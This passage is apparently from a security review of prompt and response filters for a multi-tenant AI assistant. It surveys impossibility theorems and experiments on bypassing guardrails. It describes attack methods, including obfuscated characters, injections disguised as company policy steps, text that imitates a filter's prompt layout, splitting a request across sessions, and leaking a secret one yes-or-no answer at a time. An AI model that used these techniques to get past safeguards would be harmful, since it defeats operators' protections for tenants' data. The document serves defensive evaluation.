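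Bhatt and colleagues reach a limit on rewriting without any cryptography. They consider a filter that receives a prompt and passes a prompt, perhaps a changed one, to the model. Ideally it would have three properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** every safe prompt passes through unchanged.
- **Completeness:** whatever the filter passes on is safe.

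They prove that no filter can have all three properties. Each prompt *x* has a danger score *f*(*x*), which changes gradually as the prompt changes, and the prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*. The filter turns *x* into *D*(*x*). Utility preservation means that the filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < *τ*. Completeness means that the filter's output is always safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for every *x*. The theorem also assumes that some prompts score below the threshold and some above it, that any two distinct prompts have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece).

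The proof is easiest to follow on a line. Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its danger score is the number itself, and only prompts below the threshold of 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. These prompts get arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a continuous filter must leave 0.5 unchanged as well. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the filter has passed on a prompt that is not safe.

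The general proof takes the same steps. Because the filter is continuous and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, it also leaves unchanged any prompt that safe prompts approach. The space is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, so the safe ones must approach at least one prompt that is not safe. That prompt scores exactly *τ*, and the filter lets it through. Bhatt and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also show that adding randomness to the filter, or applying a new filter at each turn of a conversation, does not avoid the problem as long as the same kind of continuity holds.

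The theorem guarantees a failure only for a prompt exactly on the threshold, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this is harmless if the operator sets the threshold where prompts are still benign. Under further assumptions, they prove the stronger result that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the danger score rises steeply enough beyond the threshold, compared with how fast the filter can lower it.

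They tested this stronger result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They sorted prompts into a grid and measured how badly the model behaved in each cell. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated a continuous filter that moved prompts around the grid. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. This is weak evidence about real filters, because the simulated one moved prompts in a direction that barely reduced their danger. Other simulated filters could make sudden jumps, and those filters worked better the further they could move a prompt. One that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left no unsafe cells.

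Most real filters are also discontinuous, meaning that a small change in the input can abruptly change the output. On the line from 0 to 1, for example, a filter could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and replace everything else with 0. Bhatt and colleagues give this as an example of a filter that preserves utility and is complete but not continuous. Exact-match filters and classifiers that block every prompt above a certain score are discontinuous in the same way.

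Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude hard blocklists, discrete classifiers, systems that may reject or redirect a prompt, and filters on the model's output. Their theorem therefore does not apply to most of the filters the vendor might buy, although their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences they address.

A filter can fall outside the theorem and still be insecure. The filter that replaces every prompt scoring 0.5 or higher works only because it uses each prompt's exact danger score. A real classifier has to estimate that score, and the theorem does not cover errors in the estimate.

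Real prompts are also strings of characters, with no smooth path from one to the next. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always fit a continuous danger score to a finite set of measurements, but this does not make the filter continuous. They therefore prove a separate version for finite sets of prompts. Instead of continuity, it requires that the filter never turn two different prompts into the same one.

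Suppose the vendor's filter rewrites an Alder employee's question "What does Birch pay?" as "What does Alder pay?". The rewritten question is safe, so the filter must leave it unchanged when an employee types it directly, and the two prompts then lead to the same result. The same thing happens whenever a filter turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one, so a complete filter that preserves safe prompts must merge some prompts. Bhatt and colleagues regard this merging as part of how such a filter works, not as a fault. However, the operator has to look for attacks before the filter rewrites prompts, because a rewritten attack can be identical to a legitimate question.

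### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov and colleagues offer two arguments that a filter which judges what a text means cannot always be right.

Models read and write code, so a filter may have to determine what a program will do. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out any procedure that answers such questions correctly for all programs. For example, a program could carry out a long calculation and then print Birch's prices, so that it leaks them only if the calculation finishes. A filter that was always right about leaks could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, which makes the problem what mathematicians call undecidable.

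Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but add that predicting a program's behavior is also difficult in practice, as malware detection shows. The theorem rules out a filter that judges every program correctly, but the vendor could still use one that rejects every program it cannot analyze. The vendor can also avoid having to judge programs by refusing all code or by running it where it cannot reach Birch's data.

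The other argument holds for texts of limited length. Suppose an Alder employee can tell the model to answer in a code that the response filter does not know. If the filter should block an answer, it should also block the coded version, since the employee can decode it. But for any innocent sentence, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one. "The printer is on the second floor" could mean that Birch pays $40 per user. To block everything that might be a coded secret, the filter would have to block every response, and the only consistent alternative is to permit every response.

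This argument requires a model that can apply any code the user describes. The models of 2023 often made mistakes at such tasks, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run programs to compensate for those mistakes. The argument also assumes that the filter examines only the response. A filter that examined the whole conversation might notice the instruction to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues say their result does not cover such filters. They suggest that the user and the model could agree on a secret key through the Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two parties create a shared key even if someone else reads all their messages. The filter could then see that they were exchanging a key but could not decode the answers. It could still block any answer that looked encrypted.

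### Secrets assembled from permitted answers

An attacker may not need codes. Glukhov and colleagues describe a "mosaic prompt", in which the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation and combines the answers. Their examples include malware built from functions that each have ordinary uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot determine which answers the attacker will combine.

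The attacker must know how to split the request and reassemble the answers, and each answer must add some information. For example, asking a model for the letters of the alphabet one at a time reveals nothing, because the attacker would already have to know the secret to put the letters in the right order.

Yes-or-no questions do this very efficiently. Suppose the shared index contains Birch's 12-digit bank account number, and an Alder employee asks the assistant whether the number is at least 500,000,000,000. Either answer rules out half of the possible numbers, and each further question can halve the rest. Forty answers are always enough to identify the number, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹², slightly more than the 10¹² possibilities. A response filter that searches for the account number will never find it, because every response is only "yes" or "no".

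Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack that, in the worst case, defeats any response filter that permits at least two different responses. The attacker tells the model to answer with one permitted response for a 0 and the other for a 1, then asks for a secret one binary digit at a time.

Mistakes by the model make the attack harder. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all 40 would be correct only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). The employee could ask each question three times in different words and use the majority answer. This would raise the chance of success to about 75% but require 120 questions.

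The questions are easier to catch than the answers. A prompt filter could block any question about account numbers, and a filter that tracked the whole session might notice dozens of similar questions in a row. But the employee could reword the questions, or spread them over several weeks and several colleagues' accounts. A limit on questions strict enough to prevent this would make the assistant almost useless to everyone else.

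Glukhov and colleagues consider a much stricter filter, which permits only a short list of approved sentences with blanks for details such as names and dates. If prompts were restricted in the same way, the operator could in principle check every possible combination of exchanges in advance, but a lookup table could then replace the model. They conclude that filtering is more a computer security problem than a machine learning one. They outline a system in which access rules determine what each user, model and tool can reach, while filters allow some exchanges that the rules alone would forbid.

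### Applying the results to tenants

All these results assume that the model can produce the forbidden output. This is often unavoidable for dangerous knowledge, because the model learned it in training. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can make a model safe without access to its internal workings.

That conclusion is too broad when applied to tenants. Unless the vendor has trained the model on Birch's documents, the model receives their contents only from the application. If an access check keeps those documents out of Alder's prompts, even a model that solves puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them cannot reveal the documents, and forty questions about an account number in them would produce only guesses.

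The results also do not rule out exact-match filters, since a simple program can always determine correctly whether a response contains any of 5,000 listed account numbers. Such a filter would miss a number spelled out in words or spread across 40 answers, but it may still be useful because an accidental leak is likely to contain the number as written in the document.

The theorems count against any claim that a general filter, which judges prompts or responses by their meaning, will stop every attack. A supplier who makes this claim should explain which of the theorems' assumptions does not hold for its product. For instance, the filter might have as much computing power as the model, or the application might accept only a small set of prompts.

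None of the theorems establishes how often a filter fails. Ball and colleagues prove that a troublesome model exists, but not that anyone uses one, and Bhatt and colleagues' main theorem guarantees only a single prompt on the threshold. A filter that misses one attack in a trillion and one that misses half of all attacks are both incomplete, but Birch could tolerate the first for a very long time.

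## Experiments on prompt filters

Experiments can estimate how often real filters fail, which the theorems leave open. The estimates vary widely with the attacker. The same filter may stop 99% of attacks from someone who has one try but fewer than 20% from someone who can try hundreds of times and learn from the results.

### Why attacks get past filters

Most successful attacks use input that the model can act on but the filter cannot recognise. For example, a large language model can usually interpret a word whose normal letters have been replaced with accented or look-alike characters, but a small classifier trained mainly on ordinary text may not recognise it.

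*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters with 12 ways of altering characters, such as inserting invisible characters or hiding text inside emoji. On average, altered prompt injections got past Vijil's filter 88% of the time, Microsoft's Prompt Shields 72% and the second version of Protect AI's filter 20%. The first version of Protect AI's filter let through 77%, so a filter can improve greatly between versions. These figures count prompts that the filter classed as harmless, whether or not a model then obeyed them.

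Other attacks use ordinary spelling and tone. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many successful injections resembled routine office notes. Attackers commonly presented their task as a step that company policy required before the assistant could finish the user's task. Real company documents also include steps that must be done first, so a filter that blocked every such note would block many legitimate ones.

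An attacker can also split a request into parts that look harmless on their own, as in the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested four models that had resisted every harmful request sent in a single message. When the attacker split the requests over four turns, between 5% and 76% succeeded, depending on the model, even though a filter monitored the sequence of turns. *Magnet* (2026) reports average success rates of 18.7% for a single message, 26% for several turns in one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions that each handled one part.

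Small classifiers are especially weak against split requests. They usually receive a fixed piece of text instead of the whole conversation, and *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found that they missed split requests more often than any other kind of attack it tested. A filter that keeps a record of each user's requests would do better, but *TwinGate* (2026) points out that attackers can spread the parts of a request over several accounts, so that no single record looks suspicious.

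If the filter is a language model, an attacker can write text for the filter instead of for the main model. Telling the filter to approve a prompt rarely works. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tried this on Shieldstral, a small filter model, by adding a sentence that told it to disregard the text above. None of 75 harmful requests got through. Kanwat then added text that imitated the layout of the filter's own prompt and supplied a harmless passage to judge. All 75 got through, apparently because the filter judged the harmless passage and ignored the request. Requests stopped getting through when the added passage was itself harmful, which supports this explanation.

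Retraining the filter cut the success rate of similar attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, measured on variants that Kanwat had kept out of the training data. But a search program that received the filter's score, and could query the filter 300 times per request, still got 47 of 50 requests through. For 26 of those 47, the program could also succeed by adding harmless text that did not imitate anything. Kanwat also tried blocking all text that contained labels like those in the filter's prompt. This rule flagged 55% of a set of harmless forms, FAQs, chat logs and similar documents, which are the kinds of documents a support assistant has to retrieve.

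Finally, the filter and the model may not process the same text. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most filter models accept only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, while prompts can be much longer. If the filter ignores everything after its limit, an attacker can put the instruction after harmless filler. HaloGuard avoids this by checking overlapping windows of text, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes instead of one. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes how an attacker can still evade a filter that uses windows by scattering an instruction through a long prompt. No single window contains enough of the instruction to look suspicious, but the model can still combine the pieces.

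Length alone can also change a filter's classification of a prompt. *Overflip* (2026) lengthened malicious prompts by repetition, and five of nine small filters reclassified at least one of them as harmless. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 92 of 100 malicious prompts at their original length, but lengthening them got all 92 past it.

Engineers can fix some of these weaknesses by removing invisible characters before the filter runs or making sure that it covers the whole prompt. Injections that look like business documents are harder to fix, because the filter has to decide whether an instruction is legitimate, and the text may not contain enough information to determine that.

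### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Four were classifier filters: Protect AI's, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The others changed the prompt, retrained the model or ran hidden checks on its behaviour.

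In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works, selects the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. Against the filters, one language model wrote the candidates and another rated them from 1 to 10. The writing model also received the assistant's output and the filter's verdict and confidence score, so even a blocked attempt could indicate whether the attack was getting closer to success. It had up to 800 queries for each scenario.

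The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. The attacker plants text in something that the assistant will retrieve, and succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task, such as sending an email to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. They obtained these results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant's model:

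| Filter | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The success rates are shares of scenarios, and the medians leave out scenarios in which the search failed. Nasr and colleagues do not give false positive rates for the filters, but the last column gives some idea of how much the filters interfere with ordinary work. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of users' tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or the attacks.

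The fixed attack predicted these results poorly. It never succeeded against PIGuard, while the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the assistant's model, the fixed attack failed every time even without a filter, so a developer who used it to test a filter on that model could have wrongly credited the filter with stopping every attack. The search succeeded on that model in 75% of scenarios without a filter and in 49% with PIGuard.

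Spotlighting, the Microsoft technique that marks retrieved text as data, did even worse. On a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist injections, the fixed attack succeeded in 1% of scenarios and the search succeeded in 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 28% and 99%. Spotlighting helped more on GPT-5 Mini, where it reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time without the user's request and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of an injection. On another Llama model, the attackers' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios even with no information about MELON, and in 95% with a full description of it.

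Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but give no success rate for any combination. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections and watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which defences they faced. Participants beat all 40 challenges. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the program attempted once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

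The share of individual submissions that succeeded was often much lower. When PromptGuard protected GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of submissions succeeded, but that was enough for someone to win the challenge. These rates are also hard to interpret, because participants varied in skill and earned more points for shorter attacks, which gave them a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, but PromptGuard probably did not make the assistant easier to attack.

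### Filters with better results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to copy retrieved text while leaving out any injected instructions. The filter also receives the user's request, so it can keep instructions relevant to the task. A preliminary version without the request stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones.

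DataFilter worked very well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. When the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most effective attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without a filter, but no attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time with DataFilter. The assistant still completed 79.4% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 81.4% without it.

DataFilter's developers then wrote attacks addressed to the filter itself, for example asking it to treat the attacker's instruction as clean data. These succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 16 to 78% without the filter. The attacker in this test knew about DataFilter but used one prepared text per case and could not revise it after a failure. The automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against DataFilter 83% of the time. It succeeded more often against every other defence in the comparison, and every time when there was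 no defence. Some of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step of the user's task.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that updates itself. The filter compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. It also compares each response with about 900 responses from earlier jailbreaks. If it catches a harmful response to a prompt it missed, it can add that prompt to its collection.

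In a test on ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, GuardrailAgent caught 93.1% of jailbreaks when it checked only the prompt and 93.9% when it also checked the response. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. It was less effective against PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt based on the target model's replies, catching 70 to 77% of those attacks depending on the target. GuardrailAgent's collection already included papers on PAIR and several of the other methods, so the test mainly measures how well it recognises known kinds of attack. It is also slow, taking an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt.

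Chang and colleagues also tested an attacker who replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the known jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 48 got past both checks on prompts and 20 of those produced a jailbreak, a success rate of 1.4%. The original prompts had a success rate of 4.9%, so the rewording may have weakened the attacks as well as disguising them. But this attacker tried to defeat only the similarity check, and one who also targeted the other check might have done better.

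In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) combine spotlighting with a reminder of the model's safety obligations and a response filter, in which the same model reviews its own answer in a fresh context. Their first design protected only the prompts that a classifier judged risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those requests accounted for 73% of successful attacks, so they dropped the classifier and protected every prompt.

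They tested the final design on two small open models, first with a fixed set of 300 harmful requests and then with an attacker who had ten attempts at each:

| Model | Fixed test, no defence | Fixed test, layered defence | Ten attempts, no defence | Ten attempts, layered defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 9.7% | 74.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 4.0% | 47.7% | 11.7% |

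The layered defence helped, even against the more persistent attacker, but it also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On safe prompts written to look alarming, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary questions would probably trigger far fewer refusals.

Fixed tests can also mislead an operator about which defence is better. On Llama, attacks succeeded at similar rates in the fixed test, 7.0% with spotlighting alone and 8.0% with the reminder alone. After ten attempts, attackers had succeeded on 31.3% of requests with spotlighting and 16.3% with the reminder.

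These studies gave their attackers very different opportunities, so their results are not directly comparable:

| Study | What the attacker wanted | Attempts and feedback | Success against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, handwritten attacks | Make a model follow planted instructions | One prepared text, no feedback | 0–1% |
| Chang and colleagues, synonyms | Get harmful content | Up to 20 rewordings, with the score from one check | 1.4% |
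| Bayoumi and colleagues | Get harmful content | Ten attempts, with responses | 12% and 45% |
| Kanwat, after retraining | Get harmful requests past the filter | 300 queries, with the filter's score | 94% |
| Nasr and colleagues, four filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hijack an assistant's tools | Up to 800 queries, with the filter's score and verdict | 71–94% |

Attacks tend to succeed more often with more attempts and more feedback, but the defences, models and goals also differ, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The DataFilter results are stronger evidence because only the method of attack and the test conditions changed, and the attack success rate rose from at most 1% to 83%.

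Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two newer ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5, as judges of what an AI agent was about to do. The judges received the user's task, the agent's files and its previous steps. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4 to 12% of successful attacks, but it also blocked 40 to 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 14 to 26%, but missed 36 to 44% of the attacks. The judges worked on recorded runs, so the experiment did not test them against attackers who adapt to them.

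### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. Suppose a fixed test makes one attempt to extract each of 100 secrets and has a 1% success rate. That rate is not enough to predict how many secrets repeated attempts would extract. If every secret has a 1% chance of leaking on each attempt, 100 attempts at each would extract about 63 of them. If one secret always leaks and the other 99 never do, further attempts would extract nothing more.

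The layered defence falls between them. On Qwen, ten independent attempts at the fixed-test rate of 9.7% would succeed at least once on 64% of requests, but the actual figure was 45%. On Llama, a rate of 4.0% would give 34%, but the actual figure was 11.7%. Repeated attempts therefore helped considerably, but less than the formula predicted.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers may find a better method. The fixed attack on PIGuard never succeeded, so the formula would predict a success rate of zero for any number of attempts, but the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

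Attackers may not need much feedback to do better than a fixed test. Bayoumi and colleagues reran their attack on 100 of the requests to Qwen, but told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. It succeeded on 41 of them despite the layered defence, compared with 48 for an attacker who could read the responses. That difference could easily be due to chance. The fixed test had succeeded on 11, so most of the improvement came from trying new wordings. Making refusals less informative would probably help an operator little, at least against this kind of attack.

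A simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. Combining spotlighting with a filter reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 62.8% to 6.6%, but an attacker with 25 attempts always succeeded. Part of this result comes from the simulation's assumption that the defences weaken with each attempt. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed about 82% of the time.

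Filters also work better together when their mistakes are unrelated. If two such filters each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. In practice, similar defences often fail on the same attacks. When Bayoumi and colleagues added the safety reminder to spotlighting on Qwen, the attack success rate in the fixed test fell only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Adding the response filter then reduced it to 9.7%. An operator will probably gain more from a different kind of check than from a second check on the same prompt.

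### From harmful requests to tenants' data

None of these experiments had two tenants. The vendor cannot, for example, use GuardrailAgent's detection rate of 93.9% to predict how many plain questions about Birch's prices GuardrailAgent would stop. It might stop none, since such questions do not resemble jailbreaks.

AgentDojo is more relevant because its attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's assistant, as Alder could do to Birch through a document in the shared index. The high success rates against PromptGuard and Model Armor are direct evidence that such a filter may not prevent this attack.

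Alder would have less information than the search program did, because the vendor would not normally show customers the filter's confidence score and Alder could not see how Birch's assistant responded. But Alder is a customer of the same application, so it could practise on its own account, where the same filter and model would process its documents. The successful searches against the four filters typically needed only 21 to 46 queries with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An employee could spread that many queries over a few days without looking unusual.

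The vendor could limit this practice by watching for repeated blocked prompts, but not if Alder had its own copy of the filter. Anyone can download PromptGuard and several of the other filters in these experiments, run them privately and read their scores. A copy of a different filter may also help Alder. Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's filter to find the words that most affected its classification, then altered those words in injections aimed at Prompt Shields, which does not reveal its scores. With one method of replacing words, this raised the success rate from 63% to 72%.

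A filter built for the vendor's own rule might perform better than these general filters. The vendor could, for example, train it on questions about other customers and give it a list of their names and products. Testing it properly would require an index with both companies' documents and attackers who tried plain questions as well as injections. An attack would succeed if an Alder employee learned something from Birch's files, even if the answer looked harmless.

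## Experiments on response filters and shared document stores

A response filter can check for exact matches to a list of text that must not be disclosed. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter against thousands of attacks and recorded no leaks. No prompt filter has done as well against a persistent attacker.

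### An exact-match filter with no recorded leaks

Deep and colleagues put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The attacker was a program built on a language model. It worked on the assumption that the prompt probably held credentials, but it did not have their values. In each round it sent ten prompts and scored the replies. It then rewrote the five most successful prompts for the next round and tried new approaches from a library of more than 40. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the model's built-in safety filters switched off.

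A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The attack on each defence continued until a reply scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | How it works | First round with a score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sanitisation | Fixed patterns and a language model screen each prompt | 39 |
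| Security directives | The system prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The system prompt gives its own rules priority over the user's | 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules stand at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Exact-match response filter | Ordinary code blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt | None in 500 |
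| All of these together | | None in 500 |

The other two of the nine configurations were a chatbot with no defence and one with everything except the response filter.

The attacker usually made little progress for many rounds and then succeeded suddenly. Direct requests for the system prompt failed, but the model often complied when a task seemed to need the real text, such as writing a program to check whether someone had hidden the secrets properly. A short test would have missed the later success. After 25 rounds, the sandwich defence had a leak rate of 0.4% and a worst score of 0.05. By round 277, these had risen to 3.8% and 0.95.

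The response filter held because no argument can persuade a string comparison, and because three secrets make a short list.

To measure the filter's contribution, Deep and colleagues removed it from the full set of defences. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 then produced a leak, and the highest score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so those 23 replies contained only fragments, such as the chatbot's name or a few words of its instructions. Each of the remaining defences had failed alone, but together they kept all three secrets out of the replies, at least in a form the scoring could recognise.

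The reported number of attacks is inconsistent. Deep and colleagues tested the filter alone in three runs and the full set of defences in three more, with 5,000 attacks per run. That makes 30,000 attacks, but they report 15,000 across the six runs. The lower figure matches three runs of either configuration, and elsewhere they give it as the number of attacks on the filter alone. They recorded no leaks, whichever total is correct.

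### Leaks that string matching does not count

The filter blocks replies that contain strings from the system prompt, and the scoring also looks for such strings, so a reply that passes the filter will score zero almost by definition. If the model had spelled the token backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss encoded and reworded secrets. Their result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but it doesn't show that the attacker failed to learn the secrets.

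The same scoring also guided the attacker, which built on the highest-scoring prompts. Because an encoded secret scored no more than a refusal, the search did not favor the kind of attack most likely to beat the filter. A fairer test would need to score attacks independently, for example by checking whether the attacker could state the token at the end.

Some attacks on the other defences worked without the model writing a secret. The attacker varied its questions and inferred the secret from changes in the refusals, much as forty yes-or-no answers can reveal an account number. An exact-match filter does not block such replies because they don't contain the secret's text.

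*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much encoding helps leaked text evade detection. The researchers trained models to copy retrieved documents with the letters of each word reversed whenever a question contained a certain emoji. Three detection methods, including one that compared responses with the documents, lowered this attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Against models trained to copy documents word for word, the drop was up to 100 points. Alder could not tamper with the vendor's model in this way, but it could ask an ordinary model to encode its answer.

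Deep and colleagues' paper has seven authors, six of whom work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The paper advises companies to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defences, which would benefit Swept AI. The main finding benefits the company less, since any developer can write an exact-match filter in a few lines of code.

### Exact matching for 2,000 tenants

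Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give a formal definition of the leak that an exact-match filter prevents. If *S* is the sensitive content in a document store and *y* is the response, verbatim leakage occurs when

some *s* ∈ *S* satisfies *s* ⊆ *y*

or in words, when the response contains a piece of sensitive text. A filter can rule this out completely if it has a list of every *s*. Deep and colleagues' list had three entries. The vendor serving Alder and Birch would need a much longer one.

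Suppose the vendor has 2,000 tenants, each with 1,000 documents, and each document contains 20 facts that other tenants must not learn. The filter needs 40 million entries, or 200 million if people commonly write each fact in five ways, such as "$40", "40 dollars" and "USD 40.00". A modern server can search a list of that size quickly. Compiling the list is harder, because somebody has to find the sensitive facts in two million documents and update the list after every upload. A program could do this, but it would miss some facts, and so would the filter.

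Short facts cause a worse problem. Suppose each tenant has ten confidential prices, each a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $500. The list then contains 20,000 prices but only 500 possible values, so each value appears about 40 times. Almost any price that Alder's assistant mentioned would match some other tenant's, so the filter would block nearly every answer about prices, even answers about Alder's own prices.

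Exact matching works much better for long, rare strings. If each tenant has 100 bank account numbers of 12 digits, the list holds 200,000 of the 10¹² possible numbers, so an unrelated 12-digit number has a one in five million chance of matching. Exact matching is therefore practical for account numbers, passwords and access keys, but not for most of the text in a contract.

The vendor could list phrases instead of facts. If each document has 500 words, it contains 494 runs of seven consecutive words, and the list for all the tenants would hold about 988 million runs. The filter would catch copied paragraphs, but it would also block standard contract clauses that hundreds of tenants share. It would allow "Birch pays $40 per user" because that phrase has only five words.

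Some facts belong to two tenants, such as the price in a quotation that Birch has sent Alder. Because that price is on Birch's list, the filter stops Alder's employees from reading their own copy. The vendor could exempt any string that also appears in Alder's documents, but then a $40 taxi receipt in Alder's files would let the assistant reveal Birch's price of $40. An Alder employee could also exempt every whole-dollar price from $1 to $500 by uploading a list of them. This would not work for account numbers, because there are a trillion possible numbers, too many to upload.

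The list can be shorter if the filter compares each response only with the documents retrieved for that prompt. But the filter then needs a record of who owns each document, and a vendor with that record could use an access check instead.

Exact matching also doesn't hide the existence of a document. Arzanipour and colleagues define an attack in which someone tries to tell, from the responses alone, whether a particular document is in the store. The store is private in this sense if nobody can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. An Alder employee who learned that Birch had a redundancy plan on file could benefit from knowing this without reading the plan.

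### Copying documents out of an index

Other researchers have tried to extract whole documents from an index. According to Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, an extraction prompt usually combines text about a topic, which determines which documents the search returns, with a command that tells the model to reproduce them. The command is the part that a prompt filter can most easily recognise.

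In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared six published attacks on four document stores. One store held 5,183 scientific documents, one held 3,633 medical documents, one held 57,638 financial documents, and one held 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. Each attack sent 200 questions, and the search returned five documents per question, so an attack could extract at most 1,000 documents. A document counted as leaked if more than half of its words appeared in the response in the same order.

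The most successful attack extracted 88.3% of this maximum from the Enron emails when the assistant ran on Gemini 3 Flash. That is about 880 emails, or 0.15% of the store. With DeepSeek-V3, an open model, the same attack extracted only 6.8% of the maximum from these emails. In a longer test, the attack covered 30% of a store after 500 questions and 84% after 6,000.

Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict leakage by multiplying the share of questions that made the model copy a document by the share of the maximum that the search fetched. For example, when this attack targeted the scientific documents through GPT-5.1, the model copied documents for 88.5% of questions and the search fetched 49.0% of the maximum. The product is 43%, and the actual leakage was 45.4%. Filters are meant to reduce the first number. A rule that stopped the search from fetching Birch's documents for Alder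 would reduce the second to zero.

They then added two filters. The prompt filter used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for attempts to steal data. If it found one, it deleted the suspicious instruction and passed on the rest of the prompt. The response filter blocked any response that was too similar to the retrieved documents.

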